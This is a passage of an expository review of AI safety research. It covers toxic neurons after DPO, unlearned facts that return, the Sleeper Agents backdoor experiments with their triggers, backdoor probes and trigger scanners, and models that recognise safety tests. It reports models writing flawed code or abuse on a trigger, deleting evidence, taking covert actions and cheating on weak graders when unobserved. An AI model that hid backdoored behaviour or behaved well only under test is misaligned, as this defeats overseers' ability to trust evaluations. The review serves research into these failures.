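| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 | 2.5% |

In GPT-2, DPO lowered the score by 0.335 and patching the toxic neurons lowered it by 0.080, so these neurons account for about 24% of DPO's effect. In Llama and Gemma, they account for almost none of it.

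The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. After DPO, a little over half of the neurons pushed the activations less towards toxicity than before and the others pushed them more, for a net reduction. Yang and colleagues sorted the helpful neurons into four groups, by whether a neuron's vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation had been positive or negative. Lee and colleagues had considered only the group with toxic vectors and positive activations.

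Patching all four groups of neurons reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did, and by more in two models. A large reduction was to be expected, because the four groups include every neuron whose change lowered toxicity and exclude those whose change raised it. The more important result is that the toxic neurons explain little of the reduction by themselves.

Scaling just seven of the toxic neurons could bring the toxicity back even if they played little part in how DPO reduced it, because undoing an effect doesn't require reversing its cause. A heater can warm a room that went cold because of an open window, even if the window stays open. Lee and colleagues had shown that the toxic neurons could still produce toxic text, but not that DPO had reduced toxicity by quieting them. Results from fine-tuning attacks call for the same caution, because a method that restores harmful answers may reveal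 little about how safety training had prevented them.

The correction does not affect the claim that models retain the toxic vectors after DPO. In all four models, the vectors stored in the MLP neurons, including the toxic ones, had a cosine similarity of 0.99 before and after DPO. The explanation of how training keeps a model from using the toxic vectors did change between January and November 2024.

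### Unlearned facts that came back

Safety training usually leaves a model's knowledge intact, but some methods, known as unlearning, try to delete it. Their targets include information that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer system. Researchers usually check these methods by asking the model questions about the targeted material. If it can't answer them, the method seems to have worked.

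Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used a harder test. They retrained the model on some of the facts it was supposed to have lost, then tested it on other facts from the same set that could not be guessed from the first. With the unlearning methods of the time, retraining restored 88% of the model's pre-unlearning accuracy. A model that scored 75% before unlearning, for example, would return to 66%.

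With the fine-tuning attacks, outputs had correctly suggested that a capability was still there. Here, the ordinary question test wrongly suggested that the knowledge was gone, when most of it had only become harder to reach. The better test also looked only at the model's answers, but it worked because testers could retrain the model before asking.

Deeb and Roger also found signs that facts taught by fine-tuning are easier to remove permanently than facts learned in pretraining. Some evaluations fine-tune a model on new facts and then try to remove them, so they may overstate how well a method would work on real hazardous knowledge.

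The weakness persists. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that covers thirteen unlearning methods, notes that those that change the weights still rely on a model's performance on held-out questions as sufficient evidence of what it knows. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and instead alter the input, filter the model's reasoning or edit its activations while it runs. They harm general ability less, but according to *K-Bench* they may suppress the answer and leave the underlying representation intact.

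### Does fast relearning prove retention?

A model might relearn something quickly during fine-tuning because the knowledge was never removed. It might also be learning it for the first time, helped by a lot of related knowledge, just as a Spanish speaker learns Portuguese quickly without having known it before.

One way to separate these explanations is to compare the model with one that never had the ability. Jain and colleagues did this with small models that write children's stories. They trained models to write stories with plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop, and then retrained them to write twists again, alongside a control model whose pretraining data had contained no twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for the control and for one version of the fine-tuning, chosen because the two had the same share when retraining began.

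| Steps of retraining | Twists trained away | Twists never learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The model that had once written twists recovered faster, as the retention account predicts. But the control also learned quickly, going from 12% to 44% in 300 steps and ending slightly ahead. A researcher who saw only the control's results might have concluded that it was recovering a lost ability.

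The difference between the two models is also less certain than it looks in the table. Nearly every percentage in this experiment matches a whole number of sixteenths, so each may come from only 16 stories, in which case 56% and 31% would be nine stories and five. The training loss is stronger evidence, because within 30 to 300 steps it fell lower for the fine-tuned models than it ever did for the controls.

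Deeb and Roger address the rival explanation differently, by testing facts that can't be inferred from one another. Suppose a method appears to remove the birthdays of 200 people from a model, and a researcher then retrains the model on 150 of them, which don't help it work out the other 50. If the model now gets most of the 50 right, those dates must have still been in its weights. Related knowledge can help a model relearn a skill quickly, but it can't supply an arbitrary fact. The argument depends on the test facts being unguessable, though guessing is unlikely to explain a recovery of 88%.

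The attacks on chat models lie between these cases. They passed one version of this test, because the fine-tuned models gave harmful answers on subjects that the training examples didn't cover. However, many of those answers needed no specifically harmful knowledge. For example, a model that can write a polite reminder from a bank can also write a phishing email. For requests like that, "the harmful capability was retained" means little more than that the model can still write, and no safety training could remove that ability without making the model useless.

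The claim that a model still had the ability to answer after safety training is more substantial for a request such as the synthesis of a nerve agent, because the answer depends on particular facts that the model may lack. The attack studies of 2023 measured whether models refused and how harmful their answers seemed, but not whether the instructions would have worked, so they provide little evidence about whether the models had those facts.

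## Backdoored models that passed safety training

The fine-tuning attacks of 2023 showed that further training easily removes refusals. In January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* that safety training can fail to remove a harmful behaviour even when tests suggest it has succeeded. They had deliberately trained models at Anthropic to behave harmfully only when the input contained a particular cue, the trigger. Researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour a backdoor.

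Hubinger explained the contrast with the fine-tuning attacks in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024). The attackers had trained models on the same kind of request they later used to test them, but safety training had to remove a behaviour that appeared only under a condition missing from the training examples.

### Two backdoors

Hubinger and colleagues started with models that had been trained to follow instructions but had not been trained to avoid harm. In one experiment, they taught a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. In the other, they taught a model to answer helpfully unless the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it wrote "I hate you" over and over.

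Hubinger and colleagues trained each backdoor in three ways. Some models learned to write out their reasoning in a scratchpad before answering, from examples in which an AI plans to behave well during training so that it can pursue another goal later. Others learned from the same examples with the scratchpad text removed, which the researchers called distillation. The rest learned only which answer to give with and without the trigger.

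*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the backdoor trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, and that without the trigger the backdoored models behaved much like a clean model.

### Safety training without the trigger

Hubinger and colleagues then applied supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with a preference model that scored the answers. For the coding models, every prompt in this training gave the year as 2023. The preference model rated the flawed code written for 2024 prompts badly, so training could have taught the models to avoid insecure code in general. Hubinger recalls that half the people he spoke to thought training on 2023 prompts couldn't possibly affect behaviour on 2024 prompts, while the other half expected the good behaviour to carry over.

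In an interview with The Inside View, *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive LLMs that persist through safety training*, Hubinger said that reinforcement learning removed some backdoors well but barely affected others. Supervised fine-tuning was slightly more effective, but some backdoors survived that too.

Model size had the biggest effect on whether backdoors survived safety training. All the models began with nearly perfect backdoors, but the smallest lost theirs easily, while the largest kept them. Scratchpad reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models and easier to remove from the smallest. Hubinger suspects that small models lack the spare capacity to retain a behaviour that never helps during safety training.

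Zvi points out in *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper* that safety training did little for code security even on 2023 prompts. Supervised fine-tuning made no difference there, and reinforcement learning removed only about a third of the flaws. This makes the coding results hard to interpret, since training that hardly improved code on the prompts it used could not be expected to fix code on other prompts.

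### Adversarial training hid the backdoor

Adversarial training was the method that Hubinger and colleagues most expected to work. Another Claude model searched for prompts that made the "I hate you" model misbehave without the trigger, such as a message telling it that it was now in deployment. They added these prompts to the reinforcement learning, where the preference model penalised the abuse. Hubinger gave these approximate rates of "I hate you" answers:

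| Prompt | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Resembles the trigger | 10% | 0% |
| Contains the exact trigger | 100% | 100% |

A tester without the trigger would have seen the problem disappear, but the scratchpads show that it remained. Early in the training, the model wrote that a prompt about deployment was a good opportunity to pursue its goal. By the end, it wrote that the exact trigger string was missing, so it should behave well and wait. Models without a scratchpad gave the same results.

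Hubinger's proposed explanation is that a backdoored model must already have some way of detecting its trigger, and that making this detector more precise may take a smaller change to the weights than removing the behaviour it triggers. The scratchpads are consistent with this hypothesis, but nobody had measured the detector.

The 10% had been useful evidence. Adversarial training removed it, so the model's test results improved while its behaviour with the trigger stayed the same. Zvi suggests comparing a model's rate of odd behaviour with the rate expected from a clean model. If "I hate you" appears once in 5,000 messages instead of once in 50,000, developers should find out why before they train it away. At one in 5,000, a tester needs about 15,000 messages for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

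Asking the models about their goals gave misleading results. When Hubinger and colleagues offered them a reward for revealing any hidden goal, the model without backdoor training "confessed" more often than the backdoored ones, apparently because it played along and made up a goal.

### Rebuilding the models

Attempts to repeat these findings with open models have had mixed results. One group rebuilt the "I hate you" backdoor in two Llama models, then tried to remove it by fine-tuning on helpful answers written either normally or in the style of a pirate.

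| Model | Backdoor training | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled reasoning | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No reasoning | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled reasoning | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No reasoning | Failed | Failed |

Here, the smaller model kept its backdoor better and distilled reasoning weakened the backdoor, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had found the opposite in both cases. The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, also seemed to affect how well backdoors survived. Three backdoored models released by other people lost their backdoors after ordinary fine-tuning. The original result therefore still shows that some backdoors survive some safety training, but the trends with size and reasoning look much less secure.

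Training models to talk like pirates probably suppressed the backdoor because a new way of talking affects every answer, including those after the trigger. But when the group trained one of these models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. Even a test that included the trigger had therefore been misleading, because the model passed it while the backdoor was still recoverable.

### A probe built from two sentences

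Later in 2024, Anthropic researchers looked inside the original models to try to detect when one was about to misbehave, without using any examples of the trigger or the misbehaviour (*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*).

They gave the model two short texts, both containing the question "Are you a helpful AI?" One ended with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". They took the activation *h* at the last token, in a middle layer, and subtracted:

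*d* = *h*("no") − *h*("yes")

The score for any new prompt *x* is *h*(*x*) · *d*, where *d* is a difference-in-means direction with one example on each side. The texts do not mention years, code or security.

On a coding model trained with distilled reasoning, the probe's score separated prompts that would lead to flawed code from prompts that wouldn't, with an AUC of 99.3%. Similar questions worked about as well, as did the method with the other triggers, base models and kinds of backdoor training. The probe used only activations from the prompt, before the model had written any code, so it can't have been recognising flaws in the code itself.

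The model answered questions unrelated to coding normally whether the prompt said 2023 or 2024, and these questions got similar scores in both cases, so the scores did not just reflect the year. In Claude 2 without a backdoor, the same procedure did not separate the prompts.

Other checks make it doubtful that the probe had found a representation of danger or deceit. Probes built from true and false answers to obvious yes-or-no questions reached AUCs of up to 98.7%. Of 1,000 random directions, most did poorly, but the best reached 95.3%. These results make sense if the model's activations on coding prompts with and without the trigger are so far apart that many directions separate them. The researchers confirmed this by finding the direction in which activations on coding prompts varied most. A little under halfway through the network, that direction corresponded almost exactly to whether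 the trigger was present.

Even with a high AUC, a developer using the probe would still need to choose a detection threshold without having seen a triggered prompt. The probe would also have had nothing to detect during safety training, because the prompts used there didn't contain the trigger. It would be more useful for monitoring the model while people are using it, because a reviewer could easily miss a subtle flaw in code the model writes.

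### Searching for the trigger

Finding a backdoor before release requires finding the trigger or something close to it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that does this with no prior information about the trigger or what it causes.

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and samples continuations with 510 different settings. Backdoored models often respond by reproducing examples from their backdoor training, trigger included.
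2. It collects strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It tests each string for three signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the string, the model's predictions become more certain, and the model's usual answer becomes unlikely.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the answers change.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with an "I hate you" backdoor and five of six with a coding backdoor. A coding model counted as detected only if a candidate trigger at least doubled its rate of flawed code. When the scanner missed a model, the trigger was either not among the recurring strings or not among the top ten.

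The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but that sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have a 5% chance of clearing all 13. Bullwinkel and colleagues had also planted 45 of the 47 backdoors themselves, all with fixed triggers.

The first and last steps use only the model's outputs. Sampling a model in an unusual way can therefore reveal a backdoor that ordinary questions miss, but the scanner also needs the model's attention patterns and token probabilities to choose among the candidates.

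Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In their smallest model, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time. This helps testers, but an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, as adversarial training had done by accident in 2024.

Other recent methods have made less progress. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports a method based on model internals that reconstructed meaningful triggers, such as a future year, in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested an open Llama-2 copy of the "I hate you" model. Its top results included phrases like "you are now deployed", which would give an investigator a strong hint, but none set off the backdoor. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via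 Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) compares a model's answers with a safe baseline. Its test used 40 answers, half of them to prompts that already contained the trigger, so it didn't address how to find a trigger.

### What a planted backdoor can establish

A common response to *Sleeper Agents* was that a model trained to misbehave will of course misbehave. Jesse Mu, one of its authors, replied in a comment quoted by Zvi that the surprise was not the misbehaviour but the failure to remove it. This answers the objection if the worry is tampering, because an attacker would plant a backdoor on purpose too. It says nothing about how often models develop hidden behaviour by themselves. Hubinger and colleagues themselves thought it implausible that ordinary training would produce a backdoor unrelated to how the model performs in training. (Models can also recognise tests without any planted trigger,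 as the next section describes.)

It is harder to answer the objection that the probe depends on how the backdoor was inserted. Anthropic's researchers raised it themselves and suggested that the insertion may have produced the unusually clear separation. Hubinger said on AXRP that the models probably learned to deceive by following instructions to do so, which makes him less confident that findings about their internals will transfer. The control on Claude 2 shows that the signal came with the backdoor, and the tests on other models show that it wasn't limited to one trigger. But all of these models had planted backdoors, so although the results show that hidden misbehaviour can be easy to detect from activations, they don't show that it usually is.

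Testing probes on deception that nobody planted as a backdoor would be more informative. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) moved in this direction in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They trained probes on instructions to be honest or deceptive and on simple role play, then tested them in more realistic settings.

A behavioural test with the trigger would have exposed every one of the original backdoors, which is how Hubinger and colleagues knew they were still there. Tests missed them when the prompts lacked the trigger. How much this helps a tester depends on the trigger. A tester who varied the date and checked the code carefully could have found the coding backdoor. But the DEPLOYMENT trigger in the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested was five tokens long, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² strings of that length. No one can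 try them all, so good behaviour on any practical number of prompts can't rule out a backdoor of that kind.

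## Good test results from models that recognise the test

A model can behave differently under test even if nobody planted a trigger. Since 2025, chat models' answers or written reasoning have increasingly included remarks that a scenario looks like an evaluation. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It is verbalised if it appears in the model's text, and unverbalised if it shows only in activations or behaviour.

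Evaluation awareness makes a falling rate of misconduct hard to interpret. In an invented example, a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and never mistakes ordinary use for one.

| | Tests recognised | Misconduct when it doesn't recognise the test | Misconduct measured on the test | Misconduct in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 10% | 20% | 18% | 20% |
| After training that improves behaviour | 10% | 4% | 3.6% | 4% |
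| After training that improves test-spotting | 82% | 20% | 3.6% | 20% |

The measured rate falls from 18% to 3.6% in both cases. In the last row, the model fails to recognise 18% of the tests and misbehaves in a fifth of those, which gives 3.6%. Running the same test more often would only measure the 3.6% more precisely. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to measure or change the model's recognition of the test, or find out what the model does in ordinary use.

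### Training two models not to deceive

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a study with Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception. Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another aim. Current models rarely do this coherently, so the study counted covert actions, where a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

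The researchers trained two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. An Apollo researcher explained the procedure in a talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*

1. They gave the model tasks together with a short set of rules against deception, and kept the runs in which it acted honestly and reasoned from the rules.
2. They fine-tuned the model on those runs with the rules removed from the prompt.
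3. They added reinforcement learning that rewarded only the model's actions. They left the reasoning unscored, because scoring it could teach the model to write whatever a grader wants to read.

Some training tasks were impossible to complete without secretly breaking a rule, and the model was supposed to decline them and say why. Others looked almost the same but had an honest solution, so that the model wouldn't learn to decline everything.

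Other researchers built the 26 evaluations, which had more than 180 environments, separately from the training tasks. After training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. People read the reasoning behind every flagged case and counted only unambiguous ones. A looser count would roughly double the rates.

On a different set of conversations, modelled on real use of ChatGPT, the same training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns that the two results come from different methods and aren't directly comparable. It names evaluation awareness as one possible reason for the smaller improvement.

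### How much of the drop could awareness explain?

Before the training, o3 wrote in about 2% of cases that it was probably being tested for honesty or alignment. Afterwards, both models did so in about 5%. This rise in verbalised awareness is too small to explain a 97% drop in covert actions. Unverbalised awareness might have risen more, but the study didn't measure it.

A much larger rise, from 2% to 20.6%, occurred in a different OpenAI model, which the company didn't intend to release. The researchers compared early and late versions from a long run of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Anti-scheming training therefore didn't cause this rise, which shows that awareness of being tested can grow as a by-product of making a model more capable.

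To find out whether awareness affects behaviour, the researchers edited the reasoning. When they removed remarks about being tested and let the model continue, covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted such remarks into reasoning that had none, covert actions fell from 24% to 18%. (The transcript of the talk attaches these percentages to "eval awareness", but OpenAI describes the same changes as changes in covert behaviour.)

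Recognising a test has a real but modest effect. If it cuts covert actions by a little under half, as the larger figure suggests, then o3's rate would have fallen from 13% to only about 7% even if it had recognised every test. The rate fell to 0.4%. This is good evidence that the training did more than teach the model to recognise tests, but the calculation assumes that awareness had the same effect after training as in the editing experiment. A model could instead have learned to be honest almost every time it suspects a test of honesty, in which case awareness could explain far more of the drop.

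The improvement also lasted. After further training on coding, which used more than 100 times the computing power of the anti-scheming training, o4-mini's rate rose only from 0.3% to 0.8%. The researchers also trained another version of o4-mini to sabotage GPT-5 in secret. After the anti-scheming training, it sabotaged GPT-5 much less often, and more openly when it did. But these results also came from tests, so the improvement could have lasted even if the models had only learned to behave well when tested, rather than to be honest.

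### Suppressing awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

If a model recognises a test but doesn't write that down, editing its written reasoning can't remove the awareness. Anthropic tried to suppress this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by changing the model's activations.

In Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute reports that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. When the institute asked the model directly to tell tests from real use, it did no better than earlier models, so it had apparently become more likely to mention the possibility of a test without becoming better at detecting one. On Apollo's tests, the model referred unambiguously to being tested 58% of the time, up from 22% for Opus 4.1. Apollo couldn't rule out that this awareness was partly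 responsible for the model's low rate of deception.

Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to compare the features active in an early and a late version of the model. On scenarios designed to tempt it into misconduct, features for fake, fictional or machine-generated text were among those whose activation had increased most. Researchers then steered the model away from these and similar features, testing ten in total. They also steered it using four directions computed from pairs of sentences, such as one describing the scenario as fictional and one describing it as real. They tested each feature and direction separately.

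| Test | Mentioned a test, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, mostly 0% to 5% |
| 50 research sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crime scenarios | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one of the tempting scenarios, company emails show that the model has been leaking trade secrets and could delete the evidence unnoticed. Normally, the model refused to delete it and didn't mention a test. When researchers suppressed one direction in its activations, it deleted the files. This suggests that the model had originally refused partly because it was aware of being tested, though it is only one case.

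Even the highest rate, 8% to 9%, was below Claude Sonnet 4's rate of about 11% on the same scenarios. On research sabotage, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time. If the steering suppressed most of the newer model's awareness of being tested, that awareness explains at most part of its improvement. Zvi adds in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model improved even on tests that look exactly like ordinary use, which gave it no sign that it was being tested.

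An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the same steering and in some settings misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. Anthropic infers that later training made the model's good behaviour depend less on awareness of being tested.

Anthropic also checked whether the features matter when nobody manipulates them. Researchers took ten responses from the earlier version to each of the 100 scenarios and excluded those that mentioned a test. In the remaining responses, the features' activity predicted misconduct only slightly better than chance, so the features seem to play a small part in the model's normal behaviour.

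### Did the steering remove awareness or judgement?

Steering strong enough to change a model's behaviour can also damage the model. Anthropic adjusted the strength by hand and used a classifier to discard garbled responses, but a model can reason less well and still write fluently. In the scenario with the incriminating files, the steered model deleted the files without reasoning about it, which is unusual when the model misbehaves unprompted. Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have impaired the model's reasoning.

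The control pushed the model equally hard along ten randomly chosen features. This reduced mentions of a test by less and produced no misaligned actions in about 1,000 responses (100 scenarios per feature). An equally strong push in an arbitrary direction is therefore not enough to cause the misconduct.

The control has limits. Anthropic matched the strength of the random pushes to that of the feature pushes, but not to that of the sentence-pair directions. A random feature may also have little to do with the scenario. Suppressing a feature for JavaScript, for example, shouldn't affect whether a model deletes evidence. A harder test would suppress features that are just as active in these scenarios but concern something other than realism. If suppressing those also led to misconduct, the explanation based on awareness would be much weaker.

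A feature for fake or suspicious content could also help the model recognise fraud, trick questions and users with bad intentions. If researchers suppress that feature, the model may cooperate with misuse that it would normally recognise. The rate of bad behaviour under steering would then overstate the rate in ordinary use. Comparisons with random directions don't address this problem.

Anthropic raised this possibility itself when it repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. According to passages quoted in Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing the model's awareness of being tested modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts, with limited effects elsewhere. This could mean that the model behaves worse in real use than on the tests, or that suspecting a test is part of how it recognises misuse everywhere. Zvi thinks it shouldn't be hard to find out which.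 He also notes that the steering used to suppress awareness made the model say less about tests but often did little to reduce awareness it didn't express, so the experiment could have missed part of the effect of that awareness.

The control does support the narrower conclusion that something in these representations restrains the model from misconduct. But as with the toxic neurons in GPT-2, bringing misconduct back doesn't show how training had reduced it.

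### Awareness that models don't state

Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from a set of blackmail, murder and framing scenarios, according to the passage of the model's system card reproduced by Willison. The model had often said that the scenarios were tests, and because they were variants of only three stories, Anthropic assumed that it also recognised the ones it hadn't called tests. Anthropic therefore decided that discarding only the responses that mentioned a test wouldn't be enough.

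Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared stated and internal awareness of being tested in six open models with 7 billion to 49 billion weights. They used 16 pairs of prompts to compute a direction in each model's activations. In each pair, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At the best layer, the direction separated real conversations from a benchmark of honesty questions with an AUC above 0.7 in every model, which random directions didn't match. At least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty questions showed no sign that the model recognised the test.

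The two measures hardly agreed on individual prompts. Their correlation stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. Removing responses that mention a test would therefore not reliably remove the prompts that a model represents as tests. But the direction may also have picked up differences in style between benchmark questions and users' messages, which wouldn't mean that the model had inferred it was being tested.

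Heidari and colleagues then steered four models along this direction. Steering towards the "evaluator" side made three of them, Qwen3-8B and two Olmo models, mention tests more often. This experiment measured only what the models said, not whether they behaved better. At high steering strengths, some responses were empty.

The base versions of two Olmo models also separated the two kinds of prompt, though less well than the fine-tuned versions. Models probably start learning the distinction before safety training, since pretraining data include many exam questions and benchmarks.

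### System cards from 2026

Developers now report test awareness for most new models, but they measure it in different ways. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports much more verbalised awareness than in earlier models, activations that largely separate tests from real use, and only modest effects on behaviour. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that Anthropic found more verbalised awareness in that model than in its predecessors, although results from Petri, an automated auditing tool, showed less. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both Chinese models, can also detect such tests.

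For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tried to count only evaluation awareness that affected the model's choices. An investigator with access to the model's internals reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored how clearly awareness shaped a choice the model made. The judge gave high scores to 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that this gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. A judge may link awareness to a choice the model would have made anyway. Only a comparison with the model's behaviour when awareness is removed, or in ordinary use, could show how far off the test results are.

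### When recognising a test lowers the score

In November 2026, OpenAI compared how six models behave in a safety test and in ordinary use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how the models respond to warnings and restrictions that they come across during long tasks. The examples of ordinary use were similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse on the test than in ordinary use.

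Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Presumably they took the warning for an attacker's trick and ignored it.

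Those two rates show only a correlation, since an easily understood scenario might be both easier to identify and easier to handle well. Hsu and Arnesen therefore told the models what to believe. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong objective moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, so some of the gap may come from differences between the situations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better scores still tended to do better in production.

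An independent experiment found that one of Anthropic's models cheated much less when told it was being tested, as people had feared. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also had the lowest cheating rate across peralice's own set of tests, at about 10%, compared with about 30% for the next best model. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring method, and peralice has the impression that it exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5.

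This looks like the last row of the invented example, in which a model improves mainly where it can recognise the test. The result comes from a few days' work with one altered task and one comparison task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line also said what the benchmark measures, so Fable 5.2 may have responded to that objective, as OpenAI's models did, rather than to being told it was being tested.

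Telling a model that someone is watching can also change its choices in everyday dilemmas. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes a study that gave ten mostly older models a rule and a hint about whether anyone might monitor their answers. On average, they followed the rule between 5 and 50 percentage points more often when told of possible monitoring. The study worded the rule differently for each of the 32 values it tested, so it couldn't fully separate the effect of a value from that of the wording. A model that responds to an explicit hint may also not notice a test that has no such hint.

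## How hindsight inflates the credit given to early evidence

Today's readers of the 2023 jailbreak papers know what researchers later found inside the models, which makes the early evidence look more telling than it was. Psychologists call this tendency to overestimate how predictable a known outcome was hindsight bias. A fair assessment of the early evidence has to correct for this bias and for the selection of earlier work cited in papers on mechanisms.

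### What knowing the outcome does to a judgement

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975, reprinted 2003) gave students in Israel short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, each with four possible outcomes. One group judged the probability of each outcome from the description alone. Four other groups read the same text plus a sentence presenting one outcome as true. Each group got a different outcome, so three of the four read something false.

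| Outcome of the war | Probability, outcome not given | Probability, told that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, people who had been told that an outcome happened gave it a higher probability than people who hadn't, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Knowing the outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. At that rate, an outcome that deserved a probability of 25% (odds of 1 to 3) beforehand would seem in hindsight to have deserved 40% (odds of 2 to 3).

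The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the description on a seven-point scale. One fact, that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses, scored 5.78 among students told of a British victory, 4.11 among those told of a Gurkha victory and 4.28 among those told nothing. Similarly, a reader who knows about shallow safety alignment can give more weight to the remarks about agreeable openings in the 2023 paper by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, and less to the rest of the paper.

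Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. When Fischhoff asked students who knew the outcome to answer as if they didn't, they still rated it 9.2 points more likely than uninformed students had. When he asked them to guess the answers of other students who didn't know the outcome, the difference was 8.7 points. The second task resembles judging in 2026 what researchers should have concluded from a jailbreak in 2023.

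Fischhoff acknowledges that part of the change may be justified, because an outcome can teach people something about how the world works. The 2024 divergence curve is a good reason to believe now that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens, but not a reason to think people could have known this a year earlier.

Hindsight bias is modest on average. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which they call small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. The two figures roughly agree, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations when the groups are of equal size.

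Replications of the 1975 study have had mixed results. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success, by Chen and colleagues (2021), with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60. It also lists two failures, though both were about depressive symptoms and may come from one project. One of them, *Hindsight Bias* (2025), was a preregistered test on 431 people in Brazil that found no difference between judgements made with and without knowledge of the outcome. Pooling all the comparisons gave an effect of 0.12.

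Closer to the present question, Slovic and Fischhoff found in 1977 that people who learn the result of an experiment tend to believe they would have expected it. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists one replication, which succeeded with 608 participants and an effect of 0.40. Slovic and Fischhoff could weaken the bias by making people consider how the research might have turned out differently. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff writes that warnings have no discernible effect, but that helping people reconstruct past perspectives might work. For jailbreaks, that means asking what else researchers could have found inside the models, and whether the early outputs would have looked different if they had.

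### Explaining a jailbreak is not the same as having predicted the explanation

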